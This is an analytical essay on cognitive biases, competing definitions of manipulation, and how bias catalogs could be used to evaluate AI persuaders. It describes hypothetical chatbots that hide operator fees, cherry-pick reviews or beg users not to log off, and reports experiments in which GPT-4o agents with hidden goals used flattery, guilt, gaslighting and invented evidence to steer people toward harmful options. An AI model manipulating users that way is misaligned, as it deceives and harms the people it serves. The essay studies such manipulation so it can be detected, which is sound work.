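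Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that ordinary people do apply probability to single cases. Most would agree that a given patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite claim a mistake. Most participants also preferred to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller rather than a bank teller, and most broke the same rule, that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, in a dice game with real payoffs. The dice game is the better evidence, since someone who takes "bank teller" to exclude feminists could defend the bet on Linda. According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, they made Gigerenzer's position sound more extreme than it was. He objected that researchers had assumed what the standards for judging single cases were, and did not deny that such standards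 exist.

Both sides accepted that people often do better when a question asks for numbers of people. Kahneman and Tversky had asked participants about a health survey of 100 men. When asked for percentages, 65 percent of participants gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When asked for the number of men, only 25 percent did. In a study Gigerenzer later described, 21 percent of 160 gynecologists could work out from conditional probabilities how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After they learned to convert the probabilities into numbers of women, 87 percent could. These errors can therefore be corrected, but a persuader who benefits from them can choose the format that makes them more likely.

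Asking for numbers helps less when people can't compare the two answers. Kahneman and Tversky described 1,000 women like Linda to several groups of students. One group wasn't asked about feminists and typically estimated that 13 to 20 of the women were bank tellers. Another wasn't asked about bank tellers in general and typically estimated that more than 50 were feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer answered that the students weren't inconsistent, because none of them saw both questions. That is a fair defense of the students, but a persuader can also show each target only one version. A seller of flood insurance could ask customers to imagine a flood caused by an earthquake and never mention floods in general.

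### Coin tosses and missing costs

Gigerenzer (2018) broadened the criticism in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*. He defined the "bias bias" as a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error, or no verifiable error. In one of his examples, most people think that two heads followed by a tail is a more likely string of coin tosses than three heads. Psychologists have called this a fallacy because both strings have a probability of one in eight.

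Suppose, however, that someone tosses a coin four times and looks for each string anywhere in the result. Of the 16 equally likely sequences, four contain two heads and then a tail, but only three contain three heads in a row. Each string appears four times across the 16 sequences, but two of the appearances of three heads are in the same sequence, four heads in a row. The difference grows with longer strings. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing three heads and then a tail at least once is about 75 percent, compared with about 50 percent for four heads in a row. A gambler who won $100 if the first string appeared during a game and paid $100 if the second did would make more than $25 a game on average.

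People nearly always see short strings inside longer sequences, so their intuition fits their experience. It is wrong only when the whole sequence is as long as the string. Gigerenzer's analysis supports this intuition but not the gambler's fallacy, the related belief that a tail is due after three heads. He accepts that the fallacy is a real error, so his analysis gives no reason to remove it from the catalog.

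Gigerenzer also doubts that biases do people much harm. Hal Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of such harm in the published research in 2016. Among over 100 studies of people with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), they found none showing that anyone could keep taking money from such a person by trading around the circle. In other experiments, people reversed their preferences depending on how the experimenter asked, but the reversals largely disappeared once someone exploited them or the participants saw what they had lost. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none. The disappearing reversals suggest looking for harm where losses happen only once or stay hidden, because people learn quickly when they lose money repeatedly and can see it go. For example, someone who buys one overpriced pension from a chatbot may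 not find out for 30 years.

### Choices people would take back

Some choices look bad by the chooser's own standards, whatever one thinks of probability theory. In the two-part problem from 1981, most people picked a pair of bets that was worse whatever happened, but nobody did when shown the same pairs already added up. These people wanted more money and chose less, so calling their choice a mistake doesn't impose an outside norm on them.

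McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that people who answer the disease problem differently under different wordings may have done nothing wrong. The usual criticism assumes that a rational person always prefers one option or values the two exactly equally. But people's values are often less precise. Someone might think a hat is worth between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. If they buy it for $15 one day and refuse it at the same price another day, neither choice is a mistake. Similarly, someone torn between saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving all 600 may have no settled ranking.

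McKenzie and colleagues report recent findings that people often don't regret their inconsistency once they notice it. Participants frequently saw nothing unreasonable in giving different answers when the same problem was framed differently, and hearing arguments for and against consistency had little effect on their views. By people's own considered standards, then, choosing the worse pair of bets is a mistake, but on this evidence giving inconsistent answers to the disease problem is not.

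People who have only an imprecise value for something can end up paying more for it. A seller who knows that a customer would accept any price from $10 to $20 will ask for $19.99. The customer makes no error in paying it, but would have been happier to pay $10. So a persuader can exploit an effect even if it involves no irrationality.

### Frames and what they reveal

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) proposed a stricter test called information equivalence. Two frames pass only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. When frames fail this test, it can be sensible to respond to them differently.

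In one of their experiments, the experimenter put a full glass and an empty glass on a table and asked each participant to pour half the water from the full glass into the empty one, then place the "half empty" glass at the edge of the table. Both glasses were now half full and half empty, but most people inferred from the phrase that the experimenter meant the glass that had started full, and chose that one.

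Suppose a surgeon says that 90 percent of patients are alive five years after an operation. The patient also needs to know how many would be alive without it. The figure omits this, but the surgeon's choice of words is a clue. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that when few patients survived without treatment, 80 to 94 percent of speakers described the treatment by its survival rate. When more patients survived without it, speakers used the death rate more often. A patient who becomes more willing to have the operation after hearing "90 percent survive" is therefore responding to real information about the chances of surviving without it.

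People who are good at understanding implied meanings can be easier to influence. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave Americans a report that girls and boys perform equally well at math. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which suggests that boys set the standard, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. Participants then said which group was naturally more skilled. Most named one of the comparison sentences as an influence on their answer. Among the 29 percent who didn't, 77 percent chose boys after the first version and 35 percent after the second. Among those who did, the gap was smaller, at 51 to 29 percent. On a separate test of understanding implied meanings, people whose answer matched the wording's implication scored 80 percent, and the rest scored 70 percent. The people who matched understood the sentence well but still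 drew a conclusion that the report's evidence didn't support.

Gigerenzer extends this kind of explanation to the disease problem. The description of the sure option mentions the 200 people saved but not the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble gives both outcomes. Some readers take the sure option to mean that at least 200 will live. According to Gigerenzer, the effect disappeared in several studies that completed the description ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"). But this addition also mentions the deaths to people who were supposed to be thinking about gains, so the result doesn't clearly favor his explanation. Joe Simmons, one of the Data Colada bloggers, ran a cleaner test by saying that "exactly" 200 people will be saved, and the effect remained.

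If listeners respond to a frame because of what it reveals about the speaker, they should respond less when they have reason to distrust the speaker. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect was consistently smaller when the speaker and listener were competing than when they were working together. But it shrank only occasionally when the speaker seemed to have little freedom to choose the frame. The theory predicts a smaller effect in that case too, because listeners can infer little about a speaker's opinion from a frame the speaker didn't choose. Some of the effect probably has another cause, such as the good or bad associations of the words themselves.

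### Defaults as advice

Someone who sets a default often has an opinion about what people should do. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein reported four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that default effects arise partly because the choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. A new employee who is automatically enrolled in a pension plan may reasonably infer that someone at the company has considered the matter and thinks saving is wise.

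Brot-Goldberg and Layton studied a drug insurance market in which some people had defaults that suited them badly. The little active choosing people did looked mostly random, and two-thirds of the variation in it came from momentary changes in the same person's attention. People who stayed with a poorly matched default later used fewer drugs. This looks more like not getting around to a decision than like following advice. If they were following advice, they followed bad advice without checking it.

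It is hard to tell from behavior whether people keep a default because they are inattentive or because they have good reason to trust it, since both groups do nothing. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, showed that the difference can reverse the best policy. A planner should choose the default that the fewest people will want to leave if staying with it expresses a real preference, but should push everyone to make an active choice if staying is a mistake. A safety team setting a chatbot's defaults has the same problem. Forcing users to choose would protect the inattentive from a default set for someone else's benefit, but it would also take useful guidance away from people who had good reason to trust the default.

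### Anchors as hints

Listeners usually assume that what a speaker mentions is relevant. Someone asked "Is Everest higher than 2,000 feet?" might suppose that the questioner had a reason for choosing that number and move their estimate toward it. If this explains anchoring, an anchor should lose its effect when people know the number is uninformative.

The evidence partly supports the view that anchoring is a reasonable inference, since random and less informative anchors tend to have weaker effects. But in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates about the United Nations even though they had watched the wheel produce it. These estimates could also be checked against the true figure, so the argument about what "probable" means doesn't apply here.

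Something besides trust in the speaker must have moved those estimates. Perhaps considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it, even if the number is arbitrary. If so, an anchor could work even on someone who distrusts everything the persuader says, although the results for random anchors suggest the effect would be weaker.

### Loss aversion as a preference

Loss aversion concerns what people want, so it is harder to call an error. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 may know the odds and simply hate losing $100. As McKenzie and colleagues put it, a theory of rational choice can't dictate a person's values. Experienced buyers are less loss averse, but still loss averse on average, as one might expect if experience corrects some misjudgments and leaves a real preference in place.

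But whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on a reference point, which can move. In the 1992 study, when $70 was added to every fixed amount so that no outcome was a loss, students wanted roughly half as much in extra winnings for each dollar they gave up. An extra $70 could hardly have changed what a dollar was worth to them. If the dislike of losses is a genuine preference, it is a preference about changes from a reference point that someone else may choose.

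Loss aversion can also conflict with a person's larger aims. Suppose someone is offered the $200 bet 100 times and always turns it down. Accepting every time would have earned $5,000 on average, with about one chance in 2,300 of losing money overall. A person who would take the 100 bets as a package but refuses each one alone makes the same mistake as the people who picked the worse pair of bets. Someone who would also refuse the package is just very cautious, and it would be presumptuous to call that a weakness.

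### The same default from an adviser and a seller

An inference that serves people well when the speaker cooperates can hurt them when the speaker doesn't. Suppose 100 people each open a pension account online and choose between two funds, one of which is already ticked on the form. Each fund is better for 50 of the people. If they compared the funds on their own, 60 of the 100 would pick the one that was better for them.

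An honest adviser looks at each client's circumstances and ticks the fund that seems better, and is right 80 percent of the time. Clients who leave the tick alone do better than they would have done by choosing for themselves:

| Who decides | Clients who get the better fund |
|---|---|
| The client, with no default | 60 of 100 |
| The honest adviser, by default | 80 of 100 |
| The seller, by default | 50 of 100 |

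The seller earns a commission on the first fund and ticks it for everyone. Half the clients get the better fund by luck. But if high fees pay for the commission and make the first fund better for only 20 of the 100 clients, only those 20 get the better fund.

A client who finds the first fund ticked can't tell the two forms apart, and reasons the same way about both, that somebody who knows about pensions picked this fund, so it's probably the right one. Only the adviser would have ticked the other fund for a client with different needs. The harm is hard to spot from any single case, because the first fund suits half the seller's clients. Comparing the defaults that many different clients received would reveal it quickly.

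A client who learned of the commission could ignore the tick and go back to choosing alone. The experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that people do discount what a competitor tells them, although they tested frames and not defaults. But people can discount advice as self-interested only if they know that it is. A user may reasonably come to trust a chatbot that has given honest help with recipes and tax forms for months. If an operator then begins paying for it to favor one fund, its tone need not change.

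### A definition of vulnerability

The third premise needs a definition that doesn't treat every influence as a weakness. It also shouldn't require bad reasoning, since the seller's clients reasoned no worse than the adviser's. The following is one that a tester could use:

*A feature of a person's thinking is a vulnerability in a given setting if someone there could use it, by means that one can specify, to leave the person worse off on average, by the person's own aims, than if they had chosen without that influence.*

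The person's own aims are the ones they would stand by after seeing the whole choice. The setting includes what they know about the persuader and whether they can compare options or check facts. This definition is narrower than the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's, which also covers influence that benefits an attacker without harming anyone. It leaves open whether using a vulnerability is manipulation, because that depends on a moral account of manipulation.

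By this definition, the disease problem is not evidence of a vulnerability. Wording changes the answers, but nobody has shown that either answer serves people's aims worse. The split bets are evidence of a vulnerability because the target's aim is to have more money, the persuader's means is to present two decisions without adding them up, and the setting is one where the target doesn't add them up either. A chatbot that showed users the combined outcome would remove the vulnerability without changing the users.

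In the pension example, following defaults is a vulnerability. This is true even with an honest adviser if nothing would stop that adviser from starting to take commissions. A tester should therefore look at what the setting allows as well as how the current adviser behaves. If the form had no default and each client had to tick a box, the habit would not be a vulnerability in that setting.

Anchoring is a weakness when it leads someone to pay too much. Say a driver thinks a repair should cost about $400, and a friend who knows equally much about cars guesses $600. Moving to $500 is sensible. If the $600 comes from a garage that adds $200 to every quote, the driver should subtract the $200 and stay at $400. A driver who trusts the garage as much as the friend will accept a price up to $100 too high. A second quote from an honest garage would usually expose the markup, so a driver is more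 vulnerable if the car has broken down far from any other garage.

Loss aversion is the hardest to judge. A family that pays more for fire insurance than it can expect to get back may be buying what it wants, and an agent who truthfully describes the cost of a fire isn't exploiting a vulnerability. But suppose a subscription service credits customers with $100 they never asked for and warns them that they will lose it if they cancel. Some will keep paying for a service they had decided they didn't need. To show that loss aversion is the cause, a tester would have to offer other customers the same $100 as a reward for staying and see whether fewer of them stayed.

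## When using a bias counts as manipulation

A salesman who opens with a high price and a scammer who invents a deadline may both exploit a vulnerability, but many people would call only the scammer manipulative. The fourth premise is that anyone who relies on a bias is manipulating the target. Testing it requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. They mostly place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves the target no acceptable alternative. Their definitions are easiest to compare on particular cases:

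- A surgeon tells a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation, and doesn't mention that 10 percent die. She thinks the operation is right for him and expects this wording to make him more likely to agree.
- An employer enrolls new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and tells them so in a letter. It expects that most will never get around to leaving.
- A man selling a used car hopes for $9,000 but asks for $12,000, because a high first number tends to raise the offers that follow.
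- A user asks an AI assistant whether to buy travel insurance. The assistant describes in vivid detail how a real traveler broke a leg abroad and lost $40,000. The company behind the assistant earns a fee on every policy and designed it to describe losses this way, but the user doesn't know about the fee.

These cases involve framing, defaults, anchoring and, in the last, loss aversion and availability. Anyone who treats every use of a listed bias as manipulation would have to condemn all four.

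### Whether the target can see the influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. They say manipulators usually exploit vulnerabilities, including anchoring and framing, but the only strictly necessary condition is that the influence is hidden. They also think the manipulator must intend to hide it.

Hardly anyone knows exactly how a message works on them, so it isn't obvious when an influence counts as "hidden". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that people need only a rough idea of who is trying to influence them and why. Smokers can tell that health officials want them to quit. But if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials in order to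 turn smokers into drinkers, the same pictures would be a hidden influence.

The assistant's fee is hidden in the same way, so this definition counts the travel story as manipulation. It doesn't count the car seller's price, because the buyer knows that sellers want more money even if he has never heard of anchoring. It doesn't count the employer's default either, because the letter makes it open. The surgeon is a harder case because her patient hears the figure but probably assumes that she is only reporting it. If so, he doesn't know that she is steering him.

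Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open, such as an obvious guilt trip. He also points out that the definition has the awkward implication that no manipulation took place if a customer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride. This puts the burden on the target, and could lead governments to educate the public when they should be restricting manipulators.

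Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also defining manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A practice can meet that description even if one customer sees through it. But they deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. In their view, a person who can't resist one has been coerced, and a person who could resist but gives in has acted on bad reasons. This view is hard to accept when a companion chatbot begs a lonely user not to log off, because the user may know exactly what it is doing and still stay for another hour.

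### Whether the target makes a mistake

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. For example, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Noggle's 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own standard, while others use an objective one.

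If the surgeon thinks that hearing "10 percent die" would frighten her patient more than the risk warrants, she is trying to make his fear more appropriate, so she isn't manipulating him by her own standard. If she is wrong about the risk, she may be manipulating him by the objective standard. The car seller is manipulating the buyer by the seller's own standard if he wants the buyer to think the car is worth more than the seller believes it is. The employer needn't cause any false belief or misplaced emotion. The assistant's story is manipulation by the objective standard if it makes the user more afraid than the chance of such an accident justifies. Applying the other standard to the assistant would require deciding whether an AI system has any view about how much fear is appropriate, although the company that designed it presumably does.

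Susser and colleagues object that people can also be manipulated into better decisions. In their example, someone plans an evening of drinking but agrees that it's a bad idea. Friends secretly arrange to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where this person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though it leads to a better decision. If they are right, the surgeon's good intentions don't excuse her.

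Noggle (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts acting against one's own better judgment as a mistake. This definition would cover the begging chatbot if the user thinks she ought to log off. It is less clear that all nagging works by inducing a mistake, because giving in to get some peace may be sensible.

### What the persuader cares about

Klenk calls manipulation careless influence. In his definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do so. A rough test is whether the persuader would have used the method even if it revealed no such reasons.

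By this test, the car seller, the employer and the assistant's operator are all manipulating people. Automatic enrollment works even on employees who never think about retirement, and Klenk says that officials who steer people for their own good can be manipulators. The surgeon is manipulating her patient if she would have used whatever wording got his consent, but not if she quoted the survival rate to help him understand his reasons for having the operation.

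Klenk accepts that his definition counts a lot of ordinary selling as manipulation, and even parents getting small children to do things without explaining why. He can accept this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. But a tester who used his definition would still have to work out which cases to object to.

His account has an advantage for AI systems, which may learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Suppose the company had rewarded its assistant only for selling policies, and the assistant had learned to tell frightening stories because they sold more. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it would be unclear who intended to hide anything. Klenk's approach could still treat the stories as manipulation, because neither the assistant nor the company took care over whether the stories helped users see their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy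 describes other possible answers. One is that only intentional influence is manipulation in the full sense, but technology can manipulate in a looser sense.

### Respect for the target's deliberation

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein called a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Susser and colleagues objected that deciding how much is "sufficient" requires a judgment about values. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein defined it slightly differently, as influence that doesn't respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition fits how people talk about manipulation, but respect is no easier to measure than sufficiency.

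Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) argues that most nudges are not manipulative, and that objections are weaker when a nudge has a legitimate purpose and is fully transparent. The employer's default seems to meet both conditions. But the book also describes automatic enrollment in programs that take people's money and time as manipulation that amounts to theft. Both work because people tend to stay with a default, so Sunstein's different judgments depend on each default's purpose and openness rather than on the bias it uses.

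*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) suggests dropping the word "manipulation" from the classification of influences. It classifies framing and defaults as "reason-bypassing" influences, which often work without the person's awareness, and playing on emotions or desires as "reason-countering" influence, which people often notice. Whether an influence of either kind is acceptable depends on whether it blocks or burdens any options, whether the person knows about it and would approve, and what their relationship with the influencer entitles them to expect.

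For example, customers expect a shopkeeper to display the expensive goods prominently, but patients expect their doctor to be straightforward. Blumenthal-Barby would therefore want the surgeon to give the survival rate and then the death rate. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant for advice expects it to act as an adviser, so the undisclosed fee makes the assistant's story much more objectionable than the same story in an insurance advertisement.

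### How the verdicts compare

The philosophers discuss only some of these cases, so most of the verdicts below come from applying their definitions. The last row also extends El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative AI outputs to human persuaders.

| Approach | Surgeon | Pension default | Car price | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of a listed bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
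| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if the patient expects a neutral report | No | No | Yes |
| Faulty state of mind (Noggle, 1996) | No, if she is correcting excessive fear | Probably not | Yes, if he wants the buyer to overvalue the car | Yes, if the company wants excessive fear |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Depends on her aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disrespect for deliberation (Sunstein) | Unclear | No | Probably not | Probably |
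| No single label; is it objectionable? (Blumenthal-Barby) | Yes, unless she adds the death rate | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Bias plus a degraded decision (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Depends on what he understands | Probably not | Depends on whether the buyer can check | Yes, if the story distorts the choice |

The approaches come closest to agreeing about the assistant because it didn't disclose the fee or say how rarely such accidents happen, not because it exploited loss aversion. With that information, the story could have been a useful illustration of what the policy covers, even though it would still have described a loss and might still have made the user more likely to buy.

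### Why a degraded decision matters

El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what someone does, believes or prefers by exploiting biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information. It must also do this in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making or undermine their autonomy.

Without its third part, El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation couldn't separate manipulation from rational persuasion. A chatbot that says "90 percent survive" is giving a relevant fact, but it may also be using a framing effect. The statement can therefore meet both their definition of rational persuasion and the first two parts of their definition of manipulation.

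Two messages about losing $600 show what the third part adds. A chatbot tells an employee that she is losing $600 a year in employer contributions by staying out of the pension plan. Another employee is thinking of leaving an expensive fund, and the chatbot warns him that he would lose a $600 annual loyalty bonus. It doesn't mention that the fund charges him $900 a year more than an equally good alternative. Both warnings are true and both might work through loss aversion, so a catalog entry for loss aversion would flag both. But the first draws attention to money the employee had overlooked, while the second could leave the other employee $300 a year worse off.

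An evaluator can often spot a possible bias by reading a transcript. Testing whether a message degrades decisions takes more work, such as comparing the choices of people who saw it with those of people who saw all the relevant figures. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may present good evidence about the benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body.

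The third part also combines the quality of a decision with the person's control over how they reach it, and these can conflict. The surgeon's wording might lead her patient to a better decision but give him less control over how he reached it. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, damage to either can count, so a test that measured only whether people chose well could miss manipulation that led them to better choices.

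### Influence that nobody can avoid

The surgeon has to give the survival rate, the death rate, or both, and if she gives both, one has to come first. The employer could avoid a default by making everyone choose, but would still have to decide how to present the options. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, argues that objecting to such influence in general is pointless because nobody can avoid it. A tester who flags every frame will therefore flag honest surgeons along with devious ones.

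Every answer has a frame, but that doesn't excuse choosing one to mislead. Some defenders of nudges conclude that if framing is unavoidable, choosing a frame deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out the door to make him late for his interview.

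A better test for a chatbot would check what determines its framing. Evaluators could ask it about two operations with the same risk, first with a fee attached to one and then with the fee attached to the other. Suppose it gives the survival rate for whichever operation carries the fee and the death rate for the other. Each answer would look unremarkable alone, and might even be a useful clue to a patient who could assume the speaker was honest. The two answers together would be strong evidence that the fee was determining the wording.

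### Manipulation without a listed bias

People can also mislead others without using any bias. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a home seller who truthfully stresses that the house has needed no repairs in ten years, although it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. A buyer who believes the house is in good condition has drawn a reasonable conclusion from incomplete evidence.

Even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly can fall for this. Suppose that a good insurer gets a favorable review from 80 percent of its customers and a poor one from 30 percent, and that a user initially thinks a particular insurer is equally likely to be either. It has ten reviews, of which three are favorable. A chatbot shows the user only those three, and the user assumes they are a fair sample. Each favorable review multiplies the odds that the insurer is good by 0.8/0.3, so the odds after three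 are

(0.8/0.3)³ ≈ 19

The user is now about 95 percent sure that the insurer is good. Each unfavorable review should multiply the odds by 0.2/0.7, so with all ten reviews the odds would be

(0.8/0.3)³ × (0.2/0.7)⁷ ≈ 0.003

That is a probability of about 0.3 percent. The user's arithmetic was correct, and trusting the sample was reasonable if the chatbot had usually been honest. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list of mechanisms, but a catalog of listeners' biases could easily leave it out.

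It is also hard to say when leaving things out becomes manipulation, since no useful answer can include everything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses the selective presentation of facts to illustrate why there may be no sharp line between rational and manipulative persuasion. It helps to check whether the speaker left out something that would probably have changed the listener's mind, as the chatbot did when it omitted the seven unfavorable reviews.

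Pressure is another kind of manipulation that a bias catalog can miss. Parents may buy a teenager a new phone to stop his nagging, even though they accurately understand its price, its usefulness and his motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a common form of manipulation, but Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation if the parents know what is happening.

### Using the list to flag cases

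So the fourth premise is false as a general claim. Someone who wants to keep using a bias catalog can reply that it only needs to flag suspicious cases, and that human reviewers can then decide which are manipulation. The reviewers could ask what the speaker stood to gain, what the message left out, and whether the target would object on learning how it worked. They wouldn't need to agree on one definition of manipulation, as long as they said which features of a message they objected to.

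How well a list of biases detects manipulation depends on how much more often the listed biases appear in manipulative answers than in honest ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbot answers are manipulative. If 30 of those 50 use a listed bias, and so do half of the 950 honest answers because framing and opening numbers that can act as anchors are common, the list would flag 505 answers. About 6 percent of them would be manipulative, only slightly more than the 5 percent expected from picking answers at random.

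More specific entries could do much better. Reviewers might look for vivid descriptions of a loss with no mention of its likelihood, in answers that earn someone a fee, rather than flagging every description of a loss. If such entries caught 25 of the manipulative answers and flagged only 38 honest ones, about 40 percent of the flagged answers would be manipulative, which would make checking them a good use of reviewers' time.

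But reviewers would never see the other 25 manipulative answers, because nothing in them matched the list. To find some of them, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 200 would contain about five manipulative ones, which could show what kinds of manipulation the list was missing.

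## What happens when AI persuaders are given named techniques

If a bias catalog lists methods that work, giving an AI persuader the names of those methods should make it more persuasive. Two experiments tested something close to this by comparing a model given only a hidden goal with one given the goal and a list of techniques. The list made no measurable difference in the experiment with 233 people, but it helped on three of 12 measures in the one with 10,101 people. Neither list named anchoring, framing, defaults or loss aversion, so the results are better evidence about lists of manipulation techniques in general than about those four biases.

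### Biases in a chat window

Most of the classic experiments used questionnaires, and a bias that appears there might disappear in a conversation. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot put classic problems to 1,648 people. The chatbot first talked about something else, such as music. It asked some people easy questions, like whether they enjoyed pop, and had others compare imaginary artists. It gave figures for the first artist, described each later one mainly by comparison with the earlier ones, and then told people to memorize the last one's details.

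The table gives the effects as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages. When the percentages are near 50, an h of 0.2 is a gap of about 10 points and an h of 0.8 is a gap of about 39.

| Problem | After easy questions | After demanding questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice, similar to the disease problem | 0.21 | 0.73 (significant) |
| Distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
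| Bus or car, with or without a note on sustainability | 0.23 | 0.57 (significant) |
| Dividing a budget, with or without a current division | 0.78 (significant) | 0.79 (significant) |
| Investing, with or without a current investment | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Job offers, with or without a current job | 0.46 (significant) | 0.58 (significant) |

The last three problems test status quo bias, a close relative of the default effect. The bias was strong in two and absent in the third. The framing results are weaker than they look. Strictly speaking, a framing effect is a different reaction to equivalent descriptions, but the note on sustainability gives people a reason to take the bus.

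Pilli and Nallur conclude that the demanding conversation made people more susceptible to framing. If so, a persuader could tire people out before asking them to choose. But a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ. The reported p-values fit groups of about 46 people. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 0.21 and 0.73 about 8 times in 100, and one as large as the difference between 0.23 and 0.57 about 25 times in 100.

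Only some of these effects persist in chat, and which ones do depends on the problem. The chatbot in this study presented fixed problems and was not trying to persuade anyone.

### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots that tried to manipulate people. Each of the 233 participants played someone with a problem, rated four possible solutions, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the solutions again. Half dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and half with emotional troubles, such as a conflict with a friend. For each problem, the researchers had designed one option to be best and three to be harmful in different ways.

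All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each participant met one of three versions:

- The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help.
- The goal-only agent had a hidden aim. Its instructions awarded 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one.
- The agent with a list had the same aim and the same points, plus descriptions and examples of 11 manipulation tactics from research in psychology and other social sciences.

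The tactics were flattery, associating the target option with pleasure, claiming superior knowledge, false urgency, guilt, gaslighting, denying that a concern matters, presenting drawbacks as benefits, inventing evidence, changing the subject and feigning innocence. Participants made three decisions each, and the table shows how often they switched to a harmful option:

| Agent | Purchases | Emotional troubles |
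|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Goal only | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal raised the rate of harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both settings. The list had no detectable further effect, though the study couldn't have detected a small one. Only 38 people discussed purchases with each manipulative agent, making 114 decisions per group. A 95 percent interval for the list's effect runs from 14 percentage points fewer harmful switches to 11 more, and it should be wider because each person's three decisions aren't independent.

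Judging by participants' ratings, the list may have helped the agent with purchases. After the conversation, participants rated the best purchase 5.2 out of 10 on average if their agent had the list and 5.8 if it didn't. That difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and for emotional troubles the goal-only agent was slightly better at promoting its hidden option. The list may also have made the manipulation easier to spot. In their comments on the purchases, 11 of the 38 people who met the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 5 of the 38 who met the goal-only agent. With so few people, that difference could also be due to chance.

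The goal-only agent had each participant's scores on a short personality test and instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with those traits before choosing a strategy. So the experiment shows what 11 named tactics add for a model already instructed to look for vulnerabilities. GPT-4o had presumably learned about flattery and false urgency in training, since people have written about both extensively. It may have used the same tactics without the list, but Sabour and colleagues report tactics only for the agent that had the list.

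That agent used the pleasant tactics far more often than the others. It associated the hidden option with pleasure in 30 percent of its replies about purchases and 46 percent of those about emotional troubles. It used false urgency, which features in many lists of manipulative tricks, in 3 percent and 0.3 percent. A tester searching these conversations for invented deadlines would have found very few, even though most people were moving to options that the researchers considered harmful.

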